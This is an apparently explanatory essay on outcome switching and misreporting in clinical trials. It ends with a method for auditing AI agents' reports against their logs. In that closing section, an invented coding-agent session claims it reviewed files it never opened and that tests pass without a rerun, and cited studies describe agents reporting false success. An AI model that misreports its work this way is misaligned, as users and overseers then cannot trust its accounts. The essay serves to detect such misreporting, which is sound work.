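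The individual estimates are less uniform than the range suggests. For Danish trials, the estimates were 2.4 for outcomes that measured benefit and 4.7 for outcomes that measured harm. For Canadian trials, the estimate was 2.7 for benefit. Chan and colleagues published the Danish and Canadian estimates in 2004. The estimate of 2.2 came from Australian trials, and its confidence interval, 0.9 to 5.3, is consistent with no difference. Ethics committees or funders approved all these trials in the 1990s, before medical journals began to require registration in 2005, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

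These odds ratios are evidence that authors prefer to report significant results in full. This usually favours the treatment, but not always. The figure for harms is high, and a significant difference in side effects may count against the new drug.

A comparison that Prieto and colleagues cite suggests more directly that journal articles make treatments look safer. Researchers checked 110 trials that had results both on ClinicalTrials.gov and in a journal. The two sources gave different numbers of serious adverse events in 38 cases, and the registry had the higher number in 33 of them.

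#### Outcome switching

Auditors who study outcome switching usually have less information, so they count a change as favouring significance if the article introduces or promotes a significant primary outcome, or drops or demotes a non-significant one. In the eight audits that Jones and colleagues could use, a median of 50% of changes favoured significance. The TARG group later put the average between 49% and 66%. Many of the remaining changes could not be classified as favouring either significant or non-significant results.

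Coders also have to make assumptions when the article gives no result for the original outcome. Shang and colleagues judged that 32 of 56 discrepant trials (57%) favoured statistically significant results. They counted omitted primary outcomes as non-significant, reasoning that authors tend to leave out such results. They may well be right, but they assumed part of what the audit was meant to test.

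These percentages are also hard to interpret. If most of the outcomes that investigators measure are significant, even a change made for innocent reasons will often give a significant outcome the most prominent place in the article. A fair test compares trials whose outcomes changed with trials whose outcomes did not. The TARG group found seven audits, covering 405 studies, that allowed this comparison. Studies with a discrepancy were between 0.56 and 1.06 times as likely to contain significant results as studies without one, so they were no more likely to look successful and may have been less so. Bias is still possible, because investigators may switch outcomes mainly when the original results are disappointing, and the new results may only partly make up for the disappointing ones.

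Chen and colleagues instead compared the size of the reported effects in the 338 trials for which they could calculate one. They used odds ratios, with a lower ratio meaning a better result for the treatment. The ratios were on average 16% lower in trials with a changed primary outcome than in the others (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). When they excluded trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The excluded trials might have shown a larger difference because they offer more comparisons to choose from, or because they differ from simpler trials in some other way.

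The audits do not show that outcome switching occurs mainly in drug company trials, and academic investigators also have reasons to want a striking result. In the review by Jones and colleagues, nine audits looked at funding. Eight found no significant relationship between funding and discrepancies, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry-sponsored trials. The TARG group's larger analysis also found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded studies.

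Outside randomised trials, the preference for favourable results may be weaker. Nguyen and colleagues found an odds ratio of only 1.06 for full reporting of favourable results in interrupted time series studies, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.53. They sampled studies with published protocols, and researchers who publish protocols may be unusually careful about reporting.

#### The antidepressant trials

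The clearest evidence of whom misreporting favours comes from regulators' files. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has files that include trials the drug companies never published. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature.

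The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and three appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgement. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

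The distortion heavily favoured the drugs, and it came mostly from the 22 trials that were never published. An audit of published articles could have caught the 11 trials that were presented misleadingly, but not those 22. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that reporting bias had diminished but persisted. Antidepressants are one class of drug, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

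### What the rates leave out

A discrepancy rate does not show whether the discrepancies were intentional. Their timing can raise suspicion. Prieto and colleagues describe an analysis of 13,238 registered trials in which changes to the primary outcome after the trial had ended were associated with significant results, though this association does not establish anyone's motives.

The rates also count minor and major changes equally. Moving an assessment by a week can add one trial to the total, and so can replacing survival with a blood test. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, give a better sense of the damage to medical conclusions. Prieto and colleagues report that adjusting for suspected selective reporting reduced the estimated effect by at least 20% in 23% of the meta-analyses in one body of work. Eight of the 42 that had been statistically significant no longer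 were. Most of the conclusions held, but a doctor could not have told from the published articles which ones would.

Finally, auditors can only check trials that have both a usable plan and an article. Chen and colleagues began with 559 eligible reports and excluded 170 (30%). Four of those trials had no registration, 92 were registered only after they ended, and 74 had registry entries without a clear primary outcome. The misreporting rate does not include any misreporting in these excluded trials.

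Other trials have a plan but no published article. Pool and colleagues found no journal publication for 193 of 544 registered malaria trials. Some of these had never enrolled a patient, but others had finished. Investigators who replied to the auditors gave several reasons for not publishing, including that the treatment was ineffective. In the studies that Dwan and colleagues reviewed, research with positive results was consistently more likely to be published. Most of the unpublished work had never been submitted to a journal, so journals were seldom directly responsible.

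A reassuring result can also be hard to interpret when trial plans are missing. Prieto and colleagues cite an examination of 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. The researchers judged only six trials to be at high risk of bias in reporting the primary outcome, but they had found a protocol or registry entry for just 123 of the 600. Investigators who register a trial properly may also report it more carefully, so those 123 trials may not represent the rest.

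Among published trials with a usable plan, roughly a quarter to a half are likely to have a primary-outcome discrepancy, and roughly half to three quarters a secondary-outcome discrepancy. Individual fields and journals can fall well outside those ranges. The percentage also depends on which version of the plan the auditors used, whether they counted declared changes, and whether they counted trials or outcomes. For example, the misreporting rate for COMPare's 67 trials is 87% when counted by trial and 24% when counted by planned primary outcome.

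## What happened when misreported trials were challenged?

Most auditors publish a misreporting rate but don't try to correct the individual articles. Among the teams behind the 89 studies reviewed in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, only COMPare tried to correct the articles it criticised. It wrote to the relevant journal about each of the 58 trials in which it had found undeclared discrepancies.

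### Fifty-eight letters

Goldacre and colleagues wrote the letters from a template so that they could compare how journals treated them. Each letter gave how many pre-specified outcomes the article had left out or moved and how many outcomes it had added without disclosure, and pointed out that the journal had endorsed CONSORT. The team avoided matters of opinion, such as why the authors had changed their outcomes or whether patients might suffer as a result. They also kept to each journal's word limit and deadline, so that editors could not reject a letter on procedural grounds.

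Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues later posted their correspondence with the *New England Journal of Medicine* online. Their first letter concerned a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The investigators had planned ten secondary outcomes, but the article reported four. Goldacre's team attached a results table that marked the missing outcomes "data not reported". The journal rejected the letter.

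Twelve months after the team sent its last letter, the journals had published 23 of the 58 (40%).

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Where | Mean delay | Articles with outcomes formally corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Online, two also in print | None online | 0 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Online | None | 1 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Print | 150 days | 0 |
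| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The median delay in publishing a letter was 99 days, but delays varied by journal. *Annals* and the *BMJ* posted their seven letters online immediately, while the letters in *The Lancet* took between 40 and 257 days to appear. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a criticism of an article and then took five months, on average, to print it, by which time many doctors had probably read the trial.

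The editors soon knew that the letters came from an organised project, and Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the editors' decisions. An editor might treat a single letter from a specialist differently, so the 40% may not apply to ordinary letters.

### The editors' reasons

Dan Longo, a deputy editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first replied that the journal had little space for letters. He added that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed it as an endorser. In a second email he wrote that articles had no room for every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare an article with the registry and protocol themselves.

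The argument about space is weak because the journal's 22 articles in the audit reported 63 outcomes that the investigators had not planned and did not declare as new. COMPare also accepted outcomes reported in an online appendix, where space is not scarce. Few readers would check a trial for themselves without some reason for suspicion, and checking took COMPare's trained coders between one and seven hours per trial.

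The journal had a better argument in its later replies. Three deputy editors answered four more of the team's letters with the same text, stating that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required correction. COMPare's letters did treat a missing questionnaire and a demoted primary outcome as the same kind of breach, and the journal's record on primary outcomes was very good. But the editors did not discuss any of the outcomes in question, and some of the omissions look important. In Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed*, COMPare's Henry Drysdale describes a trial comparing two drugs for advanced kidney cancer. The article reported four of ten pre-specified outcomes and disclosed that two of the other six were unreported, but not the remaining four. The missing outcomes included anxiety and depression at six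 months, which may well matter to a patient choosing between the drugs.

The journal's editors also sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of the hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. One concerned the change in the amount of virus in patients' blood since the start of treatment. The editors argued that the article conveyed this by giving the average amount at the start and the share of patients with no detectable virus later, but a reader can't calculate the average change from those two figures.

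Halfway through the project, *JAMA*'s editors told the team that they would publish none of its letters. They complained that the letters were repetitive and gave the number of misreported outcomes without naming them. The criticism was reasonable, because readers had to visit COMPare's website to find out what was missing. The team removed the repetition and named every misreported outcome in its remaining letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either and did not reply. The editors had also written that they would not ordinarily consider letters that simply pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes or discrepancies with a registry. That policy excludes most of what an outcome audit finds, however well the auditors describe it.

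*The Lancet* printed most of the letters, usually with a reply from the investigators. Its editors never commented, even when COMPare asked them directly whether they thought the outcomes had been correctly reported. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected an article's outcomes, in a 149-word notice on the REEACT depression trial. It issued no correction for its other trial, which Goldacre and colleagues considered similarly misreported.

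#### The *Annals* critique

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued with COMPare at greater length. In December 2015 they posted an unsigned 850-word critique, which they printed as a full page the following March. They argued for protocols over registry entries, as described earlier, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that COMPare seemed to treat any change made after a trial began as bad science. Elsewhere they called its method a simple check for an exact match in wording. Neither criticism fits COMPare's coding rules, which were less strict than the editors suggested.

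The editors also wrote that they had checked the articles against the protocols and found nothing that would justify a correction or a different interpretation. Readers could not confirm this. One article said its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the availability statement but not the outcomes.

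The *Annals* editors posted the same warning against relying on COMPare's assessments under four of the project's five comments, and added that the comments did not merit a response. After that, none of the trials' authors replied about their outcome reporting. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies. The authors might have stayed silent anyway, but the warning gave them an easy reason to. *Annals* also declined to print COMPare's answer to the critique.

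In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with all future trials. COMPare (2016) announced the change under a headline that linked it to the project's findings, but the journal told reporters that it had planned the change before COMPare raised its concerns. The rule could do more good than the five letters because it lets readers check every later trial's article against its protocol. That check works only if the protocol shows what the investigators planned at the start. *JAMA* said that it had published protocols with all its trials since mid-2014, yet COMPare found pre-trial outcomes in a public protocol for only seven of the 13 *JAMA* trials it checked.

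### How the investigators replied

Twenty teams of investigators replied to the published letters: 16 in *The Lancet*, two in the *BMJ* and two in *Annals*. In a companion article, Goldacre and colleagues sorted the replies into themes.

Many of the replies contained mistakes about the rules. Some investigators believed they could still set their outcomes after the trial had begun, or that registries had no room for details of secondary outcomes. Three teams admitted an error but named the wrong one, saying they should have updated the registry entry to match their article. Doing so would have made the change harder to find.

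Other teams denied specific discrepancies. One wrote that its article had made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the article called it the "co-primary outcome".

Several investigators appealed to trust. The PATHWAY-2 team, which had tested blood-pressure drugs, wrote that eight academics with no vested interests had devised its research programme. COMPare had not mentioned motives, and readers need to know about a change no matter who made it.

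Some replies addressed points COMPare hadn't raised. The REEACT investigators wrote that the only deviation they could see was that they had recruited 691 patients instead of 600, which they did not consider "a hanging offence". COMPare's letter had not mentioned the number of patients. Just over three weeks later, the same investigators accepted that they had "failed to be entirely transparent" about the change to their primary outcome. A public exchange that lasts more than one round can therefore change investigators' minds, or at least what they are willing to say. Few exchanges lasted that long, and *The Lancet* printed only two of COMPare's follow-up letters.

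Of the 20 teams that replied, eight (40%) clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, although six of those eight added caveats or made further mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues compare these eight with the 58 misreported trials, but most of the other teams never had a published letter to answer.

Some of these acknowledgements gave readers new information. One team explained that it had left assisted vaginal delivery out of its analysis plan by mistake. Another had not reported a blood test for liver fat because damaged samples had left the data incomplete, and it now supplied the median values from the start of the trial. Readers of the original articles would learn this only if they also found the letters, which are much less visible.

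#### What the replies can show

Goldacre and colleagues call the investigators' statements "inaccurate" rather than "misleading" because they could not tell what each investigator knew. Some investigators may have misunderstood the rules, while others may have known that they had misreported their outcomes and wanted to protect their reputations. Goldacre and colleagues also suggest a mixture of the two, in which investigators understand the rules poorly and have little reason to learn them better because they expect only one round of criticism.

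The team that wrote the letters also classified the replies, with help from a specialist in qualitative research, and some of its categories seem harsh. For example, it counted requests to post comments alongside COMPare's data sheets as a challenge to the legitimacy of the discussion. The team wanted the debate in the journals, where readers would see it, but investigators could reasonably ask to reply next to online criticism of their work.

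The sample also depends on which letters the journals published. It includes no investigators whose trials appeared in *JAMA* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 16 of the 20 replies come from *The Lancet*, which edits letters before printing them. The *BMJ* posts online responses within hours, usually unchanged, and the investigators who wrote there were often blunter. The replies show which kinds of defence investigators use, but not how common each one is.

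### What investigators say in surveys and interviews

Investigators may answer more freely when they aren't defending an article in public. In 2003 researchers in Denmark and Britain read investigators' trial protocols, then asked them privately about missing outcomes. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) found 274 protocols for randomised trials from 1994 and 1995 in the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. Only 102 of these trials had led to published articles, which the team compared with the latest version of each protocol, including any amendments.

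The 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total. In the median trial, the articles incompletely reported half of the outcomes that measured benefit and 65% of those that measured harm. The Danish odds ratios described earlier also come from this study.

Primary outcomes had often changed too. Of the 82 trials that defined one, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between protocol and article. Some trials had more than one kind:

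- 26 demoted a planned primary outcome or did not label it as primary;
- 20 omitted a planned primary outcome;
- 12 promoted an outcome that the protocol had not treated as primary;
- 11 introduced a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention at all.

Investigators had formally amended a primary outcome with the ethics committee in only two trials.

Chan and colleagues then asked the investigators whether their trial had any outcomes that they had intended to compare between the groups but had not reported in any article. Chan's team later sent them a list of the unreported outcomes it had found. Investigators from 49 of the 102 trials replied, and 42 of them (86%) initially said there were no unreported outcomes. The documents showed that all 42 were wrong. None of those who replied added anything to the list.

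These denials may have been honest. The ethics committees had approved the trials eight or nine years earlier, and investigators may have forgotten a secondary outcome or stopped thinking of it as part of the trial. But an auditor who relied only on the investigators' answers would have found unreported outcomes in at most seven of the 49 trials, while the documents showed them in at least 42.

A larger survey, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* (2005), found the same problem less often. It covered 519 trials, and 69% of the authors responded. There was evidence that 32% of those who denied having unreported outcomes did have them. This figure may be lower partly because the researchers reviewed published articles rather than protocols, and an article may not mention an outcome that its authors dropped.

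Chan and colleagues also asked investigators why they had not reported some outcomes, but received reasons for only 24 of the 78 trials with missing outcomes. For outcomes that measured benefit, investigators most often cited a lack of statistical significance, space or clinical importance, each in seven of 23 trials. Leaving out a result because it was not significant is selective reporting, and these investigators apparently gave that reason without embarrassment.

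For *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, published in 2011, researchers compared protocols with articles and then telephoned the investigators to ask about the missing outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues quote its finding that investigators "seemed generally unaware of the implications for the evidence base" of not reporting outcomes and protocol changes. Some considered non-significant results uninteresting. The interviews are further evidence that at least some of the mistakes in the replies to COMPare were genuine, because these investigators had no published criticism to rebut.

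### Checks before publication

Journals have more influence over authors before accepting an article than after. In *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) asked trial authors what editors and reviewers had made them change. The trials were published in 18 leading journals, including the five in COMPare. Of the 893 authors invited, 258 (29%) replied.

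Only eight authors said the journal had asked them to change or clarify their primary outcome, and only two of the eight described a real change. In one of those two cases, the editors and a reviewer had asked for a single primary outcome although the protocol specified two. An auditor who compared that article with its protocol would find a discrepancy and might blame the investigators.

Editors and reviewers asked for extra analyses much more often. Of the 258 authors, 94 (36%) received such a request and 83 of them complied, most commonly to avoid rejection. Only 22 of the 94 said their article identified the extra analyses as unplanned. Peer review can therefore add undeclared analyses that auditors later criticise. It also made some articles more careful, since journals asked 53 authors for a more cautious conclusion and only two for a stronger one. These figures are self-reported, and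 authors who were happy with how the journal treated them may have been more willing to reply.

Peer reviewers could look for outcome switching by checking the trial's registry entry, but only about a third had done so in a survey cited in *Discrepancy review* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2022). Two obvious remedies are to give reviewers the registered outcomes or to assign someone to compare them with the manuscript.

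#### Giving reviewers the registry entry

Jones, Adams and colleagues tested the simpler remedy in an experiment called PRE-REPORT, described in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Thirteen medical journals took part between November 2018 and October 2019. Each switched from its normal peer review to the new procedure at a randomly assigned time, a stepped-wedge design. After the switch, reviewers received a sheet showing whether and when the investigators had registered the trial, when they had begun enrolling patients, and which primary outcomes were in the registry when enrollment began. The reviewers did not know they were part of an experiment.

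The journals received 419 eligible manuscripts and published 173 of them. The researchers then checked whether the primary outcome in each article matched one that the investigators had clearly defined and registered before enrolling patients.

| | Normal peer review | With registry sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts submitted | 243 | 176 |
| Articles published | 105 | 68 |
| Primary outcome matched the registry | 40 (38%) | 27 (40%) |

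In the statistical model, the sheet's estimated effect was a fall of 6 percentage points in the share of matching articles, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 15. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a benefit. A modest improvement remains possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

The test was also demanding. Of the 173 published articles, 56 described trials that the investigators had registered late or not at all. Reviewers could not have made those articles pass and could only have persuaded the journal to reject them. Of the other 117 articles, 67 (57%) passed. An article that openly declared a changed outcome would still have failed. In their full article, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) conclude only that the results do not support the procedure "as implemented here".

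#### Giving someone the job of checking

The TARG group tried the more demanding remedy in a small feasibility study. It supplied journals with extra reviewers whose only task was to compare each manuscript with its registration and list recommended changes. The reviewers had experience with registration but did not specialize in the manuscripts' subjects. The group invited 18 journals. Five agreed to take part, and two of those sent a total of 21 manuscripts.

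The reviewers began with a checklist of 18 features. For manuscripts linked to clinical trial registries, a review took a median of 105 minutes, and reviewers often disagreed about whether a discrepancy was negligible, minor or major. The group replaced the checklist with eight guiding questions, which cut the median to 28 minutes. Pairs of reviewers usually identified the same major problems in their written reports, but they still disagreed about how important it was to fix them. For the submitted manuscripts, their agreement on importance was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.05).

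The reviewers had made 59 comments on the 12 manuscripts that the journals eventually published. The authors fully addressed 31 of these comments (53%), partly addressed ten and left 17 unaddressed, 13 of them in just three manuscripts. The remaining comment was mistaken. COMPare's 58 letters led to one formal correction of an article's outcomes. One figure counts comments and the other counts articles, but authors clearly made many changes before publication that journals seldom make afterwards.

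The study had no control group, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The editors had also volunteered, and the group had invited their journals partly because the journals seemed interested in open science. The study proposes a randomised trial and calculates that 49 manuscripts in each group would be enough to detect a fall in primary-outcome discrepancies from 33% to 10%, though the 10% is a guess.

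Only two of the 12 published articles were the main report of a clinical trial. Neither had a discrepancy in its primary outcome, but both still had at least one undisclosed discrepancy in their secondary outcomes. The group suggests that editors show the reviewer the revised manuscript before publication, which they had done for only three of the 21.

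## How can the trial auditors' method be applied to AI agents?

COMPare's coders listed what the investigators had planned, looked for each item in the article and had colleagues check the result. An auditor can review an agent's session in much the same way, using the user's request as the plan. The auditor can also check the agent's report against the log.

Most tests of agents score a task as a pass or a fail based only on the end result, without using the log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should rely on such scores without also analysing the logs. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, fail because a tool was missing, or do something harmful on the way to the right result.

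Their test case was τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, read the logs, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy in the agent's instructions. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average chance that an agent would succeed at a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

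Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that the benchmark needed better tasks rather than log analysis. But they argue that designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, and in this case the logs helped to expose the flaws. Judging agents only by their results may be reasonable for someone comparing their abilities, but it doesn't help a user who is reading a report, because many of the report's claims concern what the agent did.

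### An audit, step by step

The following session is invented. A user asks a coding agent to check the ten configuration files in a folder for passwords in plain text, replace any it finds with environment variables (which keep the password out of the file), then run the tests and restart the staging server, a private copy of the service for trying out changes. The log contains these actions:

1. The agent lists the folder and gets ten file names.
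2. It opens seven of the files.
3. It replaces a password in `database.yml`.
4. It runs the tests, and all 42 pass.
5. It replaces a password in `mail.yml`.
6. It restarts the staging server and runs a status check. The output of the check is missing from the saved log.

The agent then reports: "I reviewed all ten configuration files. I replaced the plain-text password in `database.yml` with an environment variable and did the same in `mail.yml`. All tests pass, and the staging server is running on the new settings."

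#### Choosing the sessions

The auditor should draw the sample before reading any reports. COMPare did this by taking every trial that five journals published in a fixed period. With agents, a random draw is usually easier. An auditor who started from sessions in which users complained would find many false reports but could not estimate how common they are.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 coding sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They found no report to select in 33 sessions, excluded 16 reports as out of scope, and could not determine whether another 16 were in scope, which left 435 reports. Auditors should publish such counts, since the missing sessions may differ from the rest. Taking one report per session also makes a report less likely to be selected if its session contains many reports.

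*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends picking some logs deliberately, such as runs that came close to a message limit or successes that took suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to discover problems and draft coding rules. These logs should stay out of the sample used to estimate a rate, unless the auditor corrects for over-selecting them.

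Suppose that the invented session came up in a random draw.

#### Fixing the reference records

An agent audit needs three reference records: the request, including any later user messages that changed it; the log; and the final state, meaning a copy of the files and other affected systems as they stood when the agent delivered its report. The log must be kept where the agent cannot alter it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes that auditors settle four things before reading any records: the policy or standard that applies, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor could check the claim "The agent reviewed all ten files" after deciding what counts as reviewing a file, but could not check "Our agent is safe", which specifies no standard, actions or period.

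In the invented session, the auditor has the user's message, the log and a copy of the folder. The staging server's own log would have shown whether the server restarted properly, but the company has deleted that log.

#### Splitting the report into claims

The invented report contains five claims: that the agent reviewed ten files, that it replaced the password in `database.yml`, that it replaced the one in `mail.yml`, that all tests pass, and that the server is running on the new settings. Another auditor might count the two replacements as one claim. Either choice is defensible, but the totals depend on it, so auditors need a written rule. Yang and colleagues, for instance, merged statements that repeated the same point about the same state of the work.

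Some claims are about what the agent did not do, such as "I did not modify the config." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted such a claim as supported if no logged action touched the file it named, which works only if the log is complete.

#### Matching claims to evidence

Evidence supports a claim only if it concerns the same object, the same version and the right time. The sessions that Yang and colleagues studied include a mismatch of each kind:

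- Object: a user wanted error messages to appear on a particular card in the interface. The agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the change to the card.
- Version: an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" after a health check, but the result of the check named an older version of the software.
- Time: an agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, a package of changes submitted for merging into a project. The project had merged that pull request over an hour before the agent created the fix.

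All three agents had done real work, and someone skimming the log would have found an action that seemed to match each claim.

Working backwards from a claim is usually easier than working forwards through the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a review tool that works this way. The reviewer starts from a claim and follows links to the file or output that supports it, the action that produced that file, and any check the agent ran on it. The links are a language model's interpretation, so the tool also gives the reviewer the original records.

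#### Coding the claims

Each claim gets one of four codes.

| Claim | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed all ten files | The agent opened seven | Contradicted |
| Replaced the password in `database.yml` | Edit in the log; final file agrees | Supported |
| Replaced the password in `mail.yml` | Edit in the log; final file agrees | Supported |
| All tests pass | Tests passed before the last edit; no later run | Beyond the evidence |
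| Server is running on the new settings | Status check ran; its output and the server's log are missing | Undecidable |

The last two codes are easy to confuse. The log shows that the agent never tested the finished version, so it had no basis for writing that all tests pass. The agent may well have had a basis for its claim about the server, but the auditor can't see the result of the check. A successful rerun of the tests would not change either verdict.

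Claims about "all" or "every" are easier to refute than to support. A single unopened file contradicts the first claim, while supporting it would take evidence about all ten. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that claims a person approves every external email with an attachment. One such email with no approval in a complete approval log contradicts the claim. If the company has lost the log for that hour, the email's status is undecidable, because a missing record doesn't show that nobody approved the email.

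Coders can use "undecidable" to avoid making a decision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first coded their 99 claims as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and 77% of the judgements were "partly supported". They then recoded the claims with only two options. Zhao and colleagues offer a less drastic remedy, in which an auditor who codes a claim as undecidable must name the record that would have settled it. In the invented session, that record is the output of the status check or the server's log.

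#### Listing the work that was not done

So far the auditor has worked from the report. To find omissions, the auditor checks each item in the request against the log and the final state. The agent left three files unopened and did not test the finished version. The auditor opens those files and finds a third plain-text password, in `payments.yml`, so the run is incomplete and the task has failed.

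The number of incomplete runs depends on what counts as reading a file. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file, even through a text search. They chose this lenient rule to avoid accusing an agent that searched selectively of skipping files. Many more runs would have counted as incomplete if they had required the agent to read every line. Their prompts also asked the agents to explain how they had decided what to review, so an agent that left files out had a clear cue to mention it.

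The auditor then checks whether the agent disclosed the gap in its report. In the invented example, the agent denied it. Suppose it had written instead: "I checked seven of the ten files and replaced two passwords. I did not open `cache.yml`, `payments.yml` or `search.yml`. The tests passed before my last edit, and I have not rerun them." The run would still be incomplete and the task would still have failed, but the report would be accurate and the user would know which files to check.

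A general request to double-check the work should not count as disclosure, because it doesn't tell the user what is missing. Reports can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising only false claims rewards agents for leaving out true ones. They suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one over-hedged. A good method should give the accurate report the best score.

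#### Coding a subsample twice

Two people should independently split part of the sampled reports into claims and code those claims. They should publish their rate of agreement, measured before they discuss their differences. If they don't split the reports independently, that rate will miss disagreements about how to divide a report into claims. When Yang and colleagues sorted problem claims into eleven types, two of them coded independently and reached an average kappa of 0.757. For the 435 sampled reports, one person coded and another verified the codes. A verifier can catch slips but has seen the first answer and may be inclined to accept it.

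### Four measures

An auditor can summarise the codes in several ways.

- Unsupported claims = (contradicted claims + claims beyond the evidence) / (all claims − undecidable claims)
- Affected reports = reports with at least one unsupported claim / all reports
- False success = false successes / failed tasks
- Misleading reports = misleading reports / incomplete runs

In the invented session, two of the four decidable claims are unsupported, a rate of 50%. If the fifth claim had been decidable, the rate would have been 40% or 60%, so the number of undecidable claims is worth publishing alongside it. The other three measures apply to whole reports or runs, and the session counts against the agent on all of them.

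The measures diverge once there are many sessions. Here is an invented batch of 100, with five claims in each report:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 48 of 480 decidable claims | 10% |
| Affected reports | 30 of 100 reports | 30% |
| False success | 12 of 20 failed tasks | 60% |
| Misleading reports | 20 of 25 incomplete runs | 80% |

All four figures describe the same agent on the same tasks. A company selling it could truthfully advertise that 90% of its checkable claims are supported, and a critic could truthfully write that it misleads users in 80% of the cases where it leaves work undone.

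The last two rates are high partly because they exclude successful runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports 616 false successes in one set of customer-service runs, which is 36% of the 1,730 failures but only 6% of all 9,876 runs. The 36% figure is a better guide to how an agent reports a failure, while the 6% figure is a better guide to how often a user will encounter a false success.

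Each measure can also improve or worsen for the wrong reasons. An agent could lower its share of unsupported claims by padding its reports with trivial true statements. Adding six of them to the invented report would cut the rate from 50% to 20% without correcting anything. The rate of misleading reports can rise even when fewer users are misled. If a new version of the agent left only ten of the 100 runs incomplete and misled the user in nine of them, the rate would rise from 80% to 90%, but the number of misled users would fall from 20 to nine.

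False success also depends on what the agent was able to report. In a second set of tasks, Advani took the agent's claim from a status field that the agent fills in at the end. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani left them out. Their reports reflected the design of the software more than the agents' judgement of their own work.

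The measure also needs a reliable test of failure. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, an agent that completes the task correctly and says so is counted as a false success. Advani's customer-service runs come from the successor to the benchmark in which Kirgis and colleagues found many flawed tasks, and any remaining errors would inflate the count of false successes.

### Why auditors should fix their own rules in advance

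An auditor who chooses among these measures after seeing the results is doing what COMPare criticised investigators for. In the invented batch, the headline figure ranges from 10% to 80% depending on which measure the auditor chooses. Decisions about sampling, exclusions and borderline claims give the auditor more ways to change the result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in the model, the instructions, the treatment of outliers and other respects. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any one of them without readers knowing about the others.

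Vaccaro therefore proposes that researchers register their plans publicly before collecting data, as clinical investigators do. The proposal is aimed at behavioural experiments, but most of it applies directly to audits of reports. An auditor would register:

- how sessions enter the sample and which ones the auditor will exclude;
- the rules for splitting and coding claims;
- the main measure, with its denominator;
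- the exact version and instructions of any automated judge;
- what the auditor tried during piloting, including earlier versions of the judge's instructions.

The strongest objection to registration comes from Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes. They argue that registration suits traditional experiments, which are expensive, but has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Another objection is that anyone can rerun a cheap experiment if the researcher publishes the code. Vaccaro answers that the code reveals only the final version, not the ones tried before it. Outsiders often can't rerun even the final version of an audit, because the sessions contain private code or customer data.

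Registration doesn't stop an auditor from experimenting first and registering only the version that gave the desired result. The record of piloting is meant to discourage this, though it relies on the auditor's honesty. Auditors who learn during the work that a rule was bad can change it if they declare the change, which is the standard COMPare applied to trials.

### Where the analogy breaks down

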